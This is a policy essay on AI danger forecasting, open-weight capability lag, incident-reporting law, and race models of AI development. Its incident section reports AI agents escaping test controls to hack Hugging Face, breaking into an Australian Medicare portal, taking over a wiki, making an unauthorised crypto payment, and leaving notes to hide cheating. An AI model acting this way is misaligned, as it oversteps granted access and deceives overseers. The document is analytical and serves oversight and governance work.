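People can consider factors that a curve leaves out, such as a new training method or a chip shortage. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). In spring 2026 it asked when most of its panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

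In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts put the chsance at 25 percent by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065, again assuming it happens. Allowing for the chance that it doesn't, their figures imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050. The middle half of their forecast covers 26 years, which is little help to a company deciding whether to start work on a safeguard that takes nine months to build.

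Pooling opinions can remove only some of this spread. In the panel's first report, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variance in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If discussion ended all the disagreement but left each expert just as uncertain, the variance would halve, but the standard deviation would fall by only about 29 percent.

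Forecasters have often underestimated how soon AI models would be able to do difficult tasks on their own. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest software task a model could complete with 80 percent reliability to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Even if that length doubled only every seven months, it would pass six hours by the end of December.

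Long software tasks are a large part of a serious cyberattack, so this is close to a scored forecast of a dangerous capability. Direct examples seem to be rare. In one, Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, forecasters expected an uplift of 15 percentage points, but the main measure showed none. A developer can't assume that danger will always arrive sooner than forecasters say, because adjusting this biology forecast that way would have made it less accurate. Forecasters may underestimate what models can do by themselves and overestimate what beginners can do with them, but these few cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

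### How soon others catch up

Once one model has a dangerous ability, people can forecast when others will have it too. This should be easier than forecasting its first appearance, because nobody has to guess whether the ability is possible and testers can measure it directly. These forecasts are particularly important for open-weight models. Anyone can download and modify those models, so their developers can't withdraw access or keep safeguards in place.

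Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which Epoch researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. That month Epoch also rated GLM-5.3 on its index of cyber capabilities as equal to the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

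AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a somewhat different answer in July 2026. Epoch AI has also measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in general capability.

| Tester and date | Capability | How far open-weight models lagged |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
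| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |

All these estimates fall within a year, whereas the middle half of the expert forecast for artificial general intelligence covers 26 years. The differences among the estimates still matter, because a defence that takes six months to build would have been ready in time throughout AISI's 2025 range but not at the short end of its 2026 range. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

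It is also unclear whether cyber abilities spread more slowly than others. Epoch's figures suggest that they do. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an earlier model from the same family, matched a leading model from February 2026 on cyber and one from December 2025 overall. By that comparison, open-weight models were closer to the frontier in cyber than they were overall.

A defender also needs to look ahead. The lag is the time since closed models were as capable as today's open-weight ones. The notice period is the time until open-weight models become as capable as today's closed ones. If G is the gap in index points and g is the number of points that open-weight models gain each month, the notice period is

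T = G/g

If the gap is 12 points and growth is 1 to 2 points a month, defenders have 6 to 12 months. Anywhere in that range of growth, a safeguard that takes five months to prepare will be ready in time, and one that takes 15 months will be late. One that takes nine months will be ready only if growth is no faster than 1.33 points a month.

Ivanov estimates that open-weight models gain 13.3 points a year, or about 1.1 a month, which would give nearly 11 months of notice. But in May, Epoch AI equated a gap of 8 points with a lag of four months, so the best closed models had recently gained about 2 points a month. If open-weight models gain points that fast, the notice period shrinks to six months. Planning for the shorter period makes sense if starting early would do defenders much less harm than being late.

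The effort to replace vulnerable encryption is a rare chance to compare a notice period with the time a real response takes. Anthropic and OpenAI have up to about seven months, from their announcement to their mid-2027 deadline, to replace their own vulnerable encryption. That is close to Epoch's estimate of how long open-weight models lag in cyber capabilities, but the estimate compares released models. The two companies found the weaknesses with unreleased models, so open-weight models may take longer than the estimated lag to find them. Organisations with older or larger systems may need that extra time.

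Governments seem to have begun planning for these abilities to spread. Uren (2026) interprets a June 2026 call to action by the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that they can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users. Such planning doesn't protect against theft or misuse of the leading model itself, because the notice period starts only once that model exists.

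### A date or a danger threshold

Forecasting capability scores can narrow estimates of when models will become dangerous, but it doesn't show which score is dangerous. Suppose danger begins somewhere between 10 and 30 index points above today's best score, which is rising by 1 to 2 points a month. Developers could then reach the threshold in 5 to 30 months. A perfect forecast of 1.5 points a month would shrink that range to about 7 to 20 months. The narrower range is much better for planning, but the threshold could still be anywhere from 10 to 30 points away.

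Better forecasts can still help cooperation by narrowing the range of estimates for B, the capability that unrestrained developers would reach. This also narrows the range for B − K, the restraint required, where K is the point at which danger begins. In the earlier example, knowing B exactly would halve the range for B − K. Narrowing it further would require better knowledge of K.

Loss has the same limitation. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A developer might therefore accurately forecast the loss of next year's model and still not know whether it will be able to do anything dangerous.

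Forecasters can estimate the harm that would follow if models reached a stated ability. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach with eight experts and ten superforecasters, asking how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The median expert said 20 percent and the median superforecaster 8 percent. When they were asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5 and 18 percent respectively, so such a test result would resolve most of their disagreement. Learning that AI beat humans at day-long tasks would have given them little new information because many already expected it.

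Experts and superforecasters remained far apart on harm. The researchers asked about four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the median expert put the risk above 18 percent and the median superforecaster put it below 0.5 percent. Both groups gave higher estimates when they supposed that progress became three or ten times as fast, but the gap remained. The sample was small and the experts were not typical of the field, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The participants' reasons are more informative. Experts generally thought that such rapid progress would mean artificial general intelligence and enormous changes in energy use, while superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

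## Incident reports as evidence of where danger begins

People who agree on how capable a model will be may still disagree about how much harm it would do, as experts and superforecasters did. Reports of what models have already done give them firmer evidence to discuss. An incident here is an event in which an AI system causes harm or gets past limits its operator has set. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but didn't.

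Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Testers have to think of a failure before they can test for it, and few would have thought of this one. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, likewise expects some failures to appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

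Capability tests mostly concern an attack's chance of success, whereas records of real attacks can show how many people are attempting them and how much damage results.

### What developers must report

| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Who receives reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Certain deaths, injuries and catastrophic harms, or deception by a model that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in urgent cases | In force since January 2026 |
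| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same as in California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty since August 2025, with EU enforcement powers since August 2026 |
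| OECD common reporting framework | Harm from AI, and events that could plausibly lead to it | None | Whichever bodies adopt it | Voluntary, published in 2025 |

New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, which brought the law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments kept the shorter deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law that covers incident reporting.

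SB 53 covers few near misses. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A serious case soon fell outside this definition. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their controls and exploited security flaws to break into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The models reached a limited amount of private data. California said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it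 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Reports under SB 53 also do little to inform other developers. The law's text in AGORA's archive exempts the reports from public records requests. The state may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but everyone else gets only a yearly summary, first due on 1 January 2027, that combines the incidents and removes names. The state also has no systematic way to check compliance, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), so it may depend on journalists and whistleblowers to learn of incidents that companies don't report.

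US federal guidance published in October 2026 defines an incident more broadly. According to Hoefer, the definition covers any significant action that an AI agent takes without instructions and that compromises the limits or oversight its operator put in place, even if no one outside the company is affected. The guidance has a separate category for near misses that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident, and it sets up channels for reporting both to three federal agencies. The visa applications appear to fit the definition of an incident. The guidance is voluntary, though the White House's AI task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately.

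Regulators can combine incident reports only if the reports record the same things. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) lists 29 items that a report could contain, seven of them mandatory for anyone using the framework. The list would help countries count similar events in the same way, but the framework doesn't oblige any company to report them.

### Cases that surfaced months later

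By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one case, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model came across a cryptocurrency wallet and, on 26 June, made an unauthorised payment from it to finish a task. OpenAI found out in September, and by the time the public heard about it in October, the company had a newer flagship model.

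The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

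| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw | 88 |
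| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 92 |

Australia's prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). A stricter deadline would have had a limited effect, because the clock in these laws starts only when a developer discovers an incident. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 72-hour rule would have brought its report forward to 15 August, still 57 days after the event. In New York the clock may start even later. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) described it, before the final amendments, as starting when the developer determines that a reportable incident has occurred.

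Open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones in cyber abilities, so a three-month delay could use up much of the time a government has to prepare before such abilities spread. At least in cases like this one, faster detection would save more of that time than shorter deadlines would. OpenAI found the breach by searching back through billions of training and test runs, and has since extended its monitoring to all such runs.

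In September OpenAI also set targets for how quickly it publishes cases, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). It aims to publish cases that are ready within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, though the company may issue an early notice. The incidents that affect outsiders could therefore take the longest to appear in full.

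### What a sudden rise in reports can show

Incident counts can show that something has changed before anyone knows why. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month. The daily rate rose from under seven to about 52, far too much to be ordinary variation.

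The count doesn't show how much of the rise is due to AI. Many of the breaches are thought to involve it, but a company that finds an intruder in its network often can't tell whether the intruder used an AI model. Reports can also jump for other reasons, such as a flaw in one widely used program that exposes hundreds of companies at once.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

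This makes AI a more plausible cause of at least part of the Japanese rise, though Britain and Japan may face different attackers. It also suggests that danger can grow without an advance at the frontier, if more people start using models that have been available for some time. A threshold based only on the most capable model would miss that growth.

### Why more reports may not mean more danger

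The number of incident reports depends on how much people use AI, how often it fails, and how many of those failures people notice and report. Reports could therefore increase even as a developer's agents become safer, if its business grows and its monitoring improves.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that agents carry out | 1 million | 3 million |
| Serious failures per million tasks | 100 | 50 |
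| Total failures | 100 | 150 |
| Share that the developer notices | 20% | 80% |
| Share of those that it reports | 50% | 50% |
| Reports | 10 | 60 |

Reports rise sixfold, but total failures rise only by half, and each task is half as risky as before. A list of incidents doesn't include the number of tasks or an estimate of how many failures go unnoticed, and both are needed to tell whether the models are getting more dangerous.

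OpenAI's own figures will soon have this problem. Its wider monitoring should catch more failures, while cutting models off from the live internet during training and testing should prevent some. A change in next year's total could reflect either measure or a change in the models. OpenAI's 19 cases also don't show that its agents behave worse than those of a company that has published none, since that company may not have looked for any.

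One disclosure can also lead to others. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face hack, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A cluster of reports in late summer may therefore reflect increased searching as much as increased misbehaviour. Matias and Zhang also point to a gap outside the large companies. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that models anyone can run on their own computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. Laws that cover only frontier developers may miss such an incident.

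Severe incidents can be the hardest to learn about. A candid report sets out what failed and when the company knew. Hoefer notes that this is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent the next failure. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers and reconstructed how OpenAI's agents had taken it over. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Companies will struggle to hide harm to outsiders who notice it and complain, but they can more easily hide what happens on their own computers. A model may also hide it from the company. OpenAI has published cases of models leaving instructions for their future selves to cover up cheating.

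An absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, even when a developer has searched carefully. If a developer checks 10,000 runs at random and finds no failures, it can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That would still allow up to about 300,000 failures in a billion runs.

### Early warning or proof

Most of the published incidents did little damage. They show that models can break into some systems and ignore some instructions, but the danger threshold concerns much worse harm. The incidents may also result as much from poor safeguards as from capable models. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic precautions would have prevented a lot of them, while OpenAI blames both its own security and the unexpectedly fast growth of its models' abilities. If better security stops the incidents, it has raised K, the capability at which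 danger begins, and developers need less restraint than the incidents first suggested.

How much we can learn about K from a near miss depends on how reliably near misses accompany danger. Suppose again that K is equally likely to lie anywhere from 60 to 80, and that a model with a capability of 65 is in wide use. There is a 25 percent chance that it is already past the threshold. Suppose also that, in a year, a model past the threshold has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a 90 percent chance of producing at least one near miss, while a model below it can't cause a catastrophe and has a 10 percent chance of producing a near miss.

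| Evidence after one year | Chance that the model is past the danger threshold |
|---|---|
| No catastrophe, and nobody tracks near misses | 21% |
| No near miss, and any would have come to light | 4% |
| No near miss, but any had only a 50 percent chance of coming to light | 16% |
| A near miss comes to light | 75% |

A year without a catastrophe gives little reassurance that AI capabilities are still below the threshold where danger begins. The absence of near misses can be reassuring if developers are good at finding and reporting them, but poor reporting removes most of that reassurance. A near miss that becomes known is just as alarming when reporting is poor, as long as developers are equally likely to conceal one whether capabilities are below or above the threshold.

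In this example, a near miss is mainly evidence that the AI model has already crossed the threshold. This evidence comes too late in the laboratory games, where a shortfall settles the outcome. It may come in time if crossing the threshold brings a continuing risk, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because developers can then withdraw the AI model or add safeguards before the disaster happens.

Near misses can give earlier warning when several safeguards must fail before anyone is hurt. Suppose there are three safeguards, and each fails independently one time in ten. On average, all three fail in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, and exactly two fail in 27. A developer that records those cases will usually have many warnings before the first disaster, and it can see which safeguards fail most often. But a new model that can defeat one safeguard may be able to defeat all three by the same method.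 Failures would then no longer be independent, and the developer might see few or no near misses before serious harm.

The usefulness of incident reports also depends on the kind of danger. Small cyberattacks are common and resemble large ones in many ways, so they can show that attackers are getting better or more numerous. An engineered pandemic may not be preceded by smaller ones. The closest equivalents would be failed attempts and requests for help that a model refused, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to report either.

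## When shared information speeds up the race

Developers can use incident reports, forecasts and test results to learn about danger, but also to learn how far along their rivals are. A developer that finds a competitor close behind may cut back on precautions to win. Better shared information could therefore make a catastrophe more likely even if every report is accurate.

### A race in which knowledge does harm

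*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

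The chance of disaster depends on what the teams know when they choose. For two teams, the model's equilibria give these figures:

| What each team knows | Fierce rivalry, capability matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 2) | Milder rivalry, capability matters little (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

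In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability. A team in that position sees an even chance of winning, so it has no special reason to gamble on safety. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones cut safety, since they would probably lose otherwise. When they know each other's capability too, the danger comes from close races.

In the first column, a developer that has a capability of 1.6 and knows only its own capability does best by choosing a safety level of 0.8, which means a 20 percent chance of disaster if it wins. Suppose it then learns that its rival's capability is 1.5. If it stays at 0.8, its score is 0.8, and the rival can win by choosing a safety level just below 0.7. To prevent that, the developer has to drop to 0.1. Its score is then 1.5, which the rival can match only by abandoning all precautions and making disaster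 certain. Learning the rival's capability has therefore raised the risk from 20 to 90 percent. If the rival's capability had been 0.5, the developer could have taken every precaution and still won.

Developers can't really choose the first row of the table, because they have to test their own models to know what they are selling. That leaves the other two rows, and neither is better in every case, since in the model sharing does harm in the fierce race and helps in the milder one.

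### When openness makes a race safer

In that model, the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂ (again capability minus safety), the first wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where e is here the usual mathematical constant and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 2, 60 percent if m is 4 and 88 percent if m is 20.

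How much close rivals are tempted to cut corners depends on the race's decisiveness, m, which is higher when small advantages matter more and luck matters less. Suppose two states know that they are equally capable, and each regards the other's victory as no better than disaster. According to the equations, both choose full safety if m is 2 or less, so discovering a tie is harmless when the race depends mostly on luck. Above that, each chooses a safety level of 2/m, which is 0.5 when m is 4 and 0.1 when m is 20, so discovering a tie is disastrous in a highly decisive race.

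Openness can also reduce risk by showing states that they are far apart. A weak state that can't see its rival's position may gamble in case the rival is weak too, but it has less reason to gamble if it can see that it is hopelessly behind. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, this benefit outweighs the harm from close races until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. Above that, secrecy is safer. The researchers expect decisiveness to be low in a new field, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high in the final stages of a race.

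Nobody has measured m for AI. Developers can predict some gains from extra computing power, which suggests a fairly decisive race, but an unexpected advance in training methods can still overturn a lead. A wide gap doesn't always reduce the risk. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. In related work, Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a wide gap raises the risk when hostility is high.

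Some evidence suggests that people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid but riskier kind. People chose the risky kind more often after their rival had done so. They also seemed to choose it more when behind, but that result was less consistent. The researchers looked for these patterns only after the data had failed to support their original hypotheses. Every player could see what the rival did, so the experiment doesn't show whether secrecy would have made anyone more careful.

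Both race models leave out uncertainty about danger, which is a larger gap in the case against sharing. Every team in them knows exactly how much risk it runs at each level of safety, and can only learn how capable each team is. The models therefore give a reason to be careful about publishing rankings of developers, but they don't count against learning where danger begins.

### Four kinds of information

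Shared findings can carry at least four kinds of information, with different effects on a race.

| Information | Likely effect on a race | Must a pooled evaluation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is ahead | Can make close rivals cut safety, but also lets them check one another's restraint | Only in part, such as whether a model passed an agreed level |
| How a developer obtained a capability | Helps rivals catch up | No |
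| How dangerous the capability is | Gives every developer a reason for restraint | Yes, though not the details of an attack |
| Which safeguards work | Reduces danger whoever is ahead | Yes, if others are to use them, though not how to defeat them |

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines how the categories overlap in practice. Some safety methods, such as training models on human feedback, also make the models more useful. Tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons can expose national secrets. But a state can sometimes share a safeguard without revealing much else. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive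 weapons information.

News about danger is hard to separate from news about progress. When Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, it alerted defenders to the need to act, but also let competitors know that such a model existed. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) points out that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. They do show that news of progress can provoke a quick response in mathematics. OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

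In Ding's model, a laboratory finds proof of a hazard and decides whether to warn the public. A rival then decides whether to speed up. In the numerical example, speeding up after a confirmed hazard lowers the rival's payoff by 6 units but adds 10 if the laboratory has reached an advanced stage. The rival therefore speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60 percent likely to be advanced. Of the laboratories that find such a hazard, 70 percent are advanced, so if all of them had to publish, the rival would always speed up.

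Advanced laboratories have more to lose from pursuit, so when warnings are voluntary they publish 18 percent of their findings, compared with 28 percent for other laboratories. This lowers the chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory to exactly 60 percent, and the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. Ding then adds a confidential channel to defenders that provides two-thirds as much protection as a public warning. Some advanced laboratories switch to it, the rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much.

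Even the public warnings are worthwhile in this example. Ding also proves that voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if avoiding one is a laboratory's only reason to warn, since the laboratory would stay silent if it expected the rival's response to do more harm than the warning prevented. This result can fail when there are large outside rewards for reporting. It also assumes that the laboratory and everyone else face the same accident, so it may not hold if a warning protects the laboratory's customers while the faster race endangers other people.

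### Reporting only whether a model passed

Testers can limit what rivals learn about progress by reporting only whether a model passed an agreed level, not its score. In the earlier example, if the developer with a capability of 1.6 hears only that its rival has passed level 1, it can't tell whether it is ahead by 0.5, ahead by 0.1 or behind. But it still learns that the rival is a serious competitor.

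Testers would conceal more by reporting on a whole group. If five developers submit models and the testers announce that at least one passed, everyone learns that the dangerous capability exists. A developer whose model failed knows that at least one of the other four passed, but not which. With two developers, the one whose model failed would know that the other's had passed.

Secure hardware could let testers produce such a result without seeing the model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works in four steps:

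1. The developer encrypts its model, and the auditor encrypts the test.
2. Both load their files into a sealed part of a computer that neither can look inside.
3. The computer runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. It also publishes a signed record that ties the result to that exact model and that exact test.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a similar arrangement and notes that hiding the test prevents a developer from training its model to underperform on it.

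The prototype is far from ready for frontier models. Schnabl and colleagues used a small version of Llama 3.1 and had to compress it further. The compressed model scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed one, so such an audit could understate what the real model can do. Running it cost about 22 times as much as on an ordinary graphics processor, though they expect better hardware to cut this to about five times. Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the hardware.

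Publishing only a pass or a fail can also hide mistakes. If each institute in the 2024 joint exercise had done this, the software error behind their conflicting maths scores could have gone unnoticed. Having independent auditors privately review the full records would reduce this risk.

### Reassuring news and alarming news

Tests may show that danger is further off than people feared. If they are right, developers can safely restrain themselves less, which is a benefit, but they may relax too far. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, firms consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster, so they can stop restraining themselves while the risk to everyone else is still large. With the values from one of their illustrations, lasting joint restraint requires a hazard rate of at least 0.5. If new evidence lowered the firms' estimate from 0.9 to 0.4, joint restraint would stop being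 an equilibrium, although the risk would have fallen by only a little more than half.

Reassurance is especially harmful when it is wrong, as in the simulations where a few players falsely reported that no contributions were needed. It is less clear how people respond to good news that is true, because in the two experiments with early-warning signals, the new range for the threshold was always centred at the same point as the old one or higher, so no group learned that it could safely give less.

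News that a rival state is close to a decisive capability could be even more dangerous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what other governments might do if they thought American AI would soon let the United States impose its will on them permanently. Some might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Such an advantage may be technically impossible, but a government could still act out of fear of it. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. A company's test results could add to this fear, since Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

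Patell and Guest argue that rivals are easier to reassure when they doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States is about to get one. A detailed public account of a model's military uses could remove those doubts. A report that the model had passed a safety level, with evidence of the safeguards on it, would be less provocative.

### What secrecy does instead

Rivals who can't see one another's progress may assume they are behind. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States quickly built up its own missiles. By 1961, when it learned that it was actually ahead, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu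 and colleagues suggest that credible information about the Soviet arsenal might have prevented this race.

Their other cases show that openness can also start races. The public launch of Sputnik led the United States to speed up its own satellite programme, which launched a satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to do the same. The researchers chose these examples to fit the model's predictions, so they illustrate the model but don't test it. Sputnik and the missile boasts also differed in whether outsiders could check them, which is a reason to verify any results that are shared.

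The strongest reason for openness comes from models in which rivals can respond to what they see. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, so knowledge of a rival can only help them compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can slow down together and resume racing if one of them cheats. Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, and a firm can hide a new AI system for six months before deploying it. If the firm secretly races during that time, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. At low risk, joint restraint fails however short this delay is. At intermediate risk, it survives only if the delay is short enough, and at high risk it can survive any delay.

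Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay. The evaluator would have to reveal something about who is ahead, and in the simpler race models that information does the most harm. Reporting only whether each company has stayed below an agreed level might be enough to expose cheating without publishing a ranking.

Small improvements in openness may not help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop for good but learn of a rival's stop only after a delay. If the delay is very long, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival noticing in time. With a shorter delay, each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. When firms only partly trust each other to be rational, this temptation to wait can prevent an early stop that was possible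 with a longer delay. The early stop becomes possible again only when the delay is very short.

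## If-then commitments and their record

Developers who disagree about when AI will become dangerous may still agree on what they would do if it did. An if-then commitment puts that agreement in writing. Anthropic adopted one in September 2023 and has since reached some of its triggers and rewritten others.

### The parts of the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, described how they work in the Carnegie Endowment paper. A developer names a dangerous capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or halt until it does. Karnofsky disclosed in the paper that he is married to Anthropic's president, and he joined the company in January 2025.

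His main example is a model that can guide someone through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a college graduate with no relevant expertise and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. It then needs strong protection against misuse and theft.

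Nobody can run the ideal test, which would have novices build and release a real weapon, so developers use easier tasks and add a buffer. The buffer means that safeguards take effect when a model seems close to the tripwire. Anthropic's first policy set it at a sixfold increase in the scale of training. The company dropped that figure in October 2024 because it couldn't predict capabilities well enough to justify a specific number.

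The scheme is attractive because developers bear most of the cost only if the capability appears. Suppose a halt would cost a developer $1 billion. A developer that sees an 80 percent chance of reaching the tripwire within two years has an expected cost of $800 million, while one that sees a 5 percent chance has an expected cost of $50 million. An immediate halt would cost each the full $1 billion, which the second would consider almost certainly wasted. Both can sign the conditional promise, the first because it expects safeguards soon and the second because it expects to do little more than run tests.

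The sceptical developer has then promised something it doesn't expect to have to do, and nobody learns how firmly it meant the promise until the trigger is reached. The promise still requires work before then, because a developer that wants to avoid a halt has to start building safeguards early. Karnofsky counts this as one of the scheme's main benefits.

### From company policies to law

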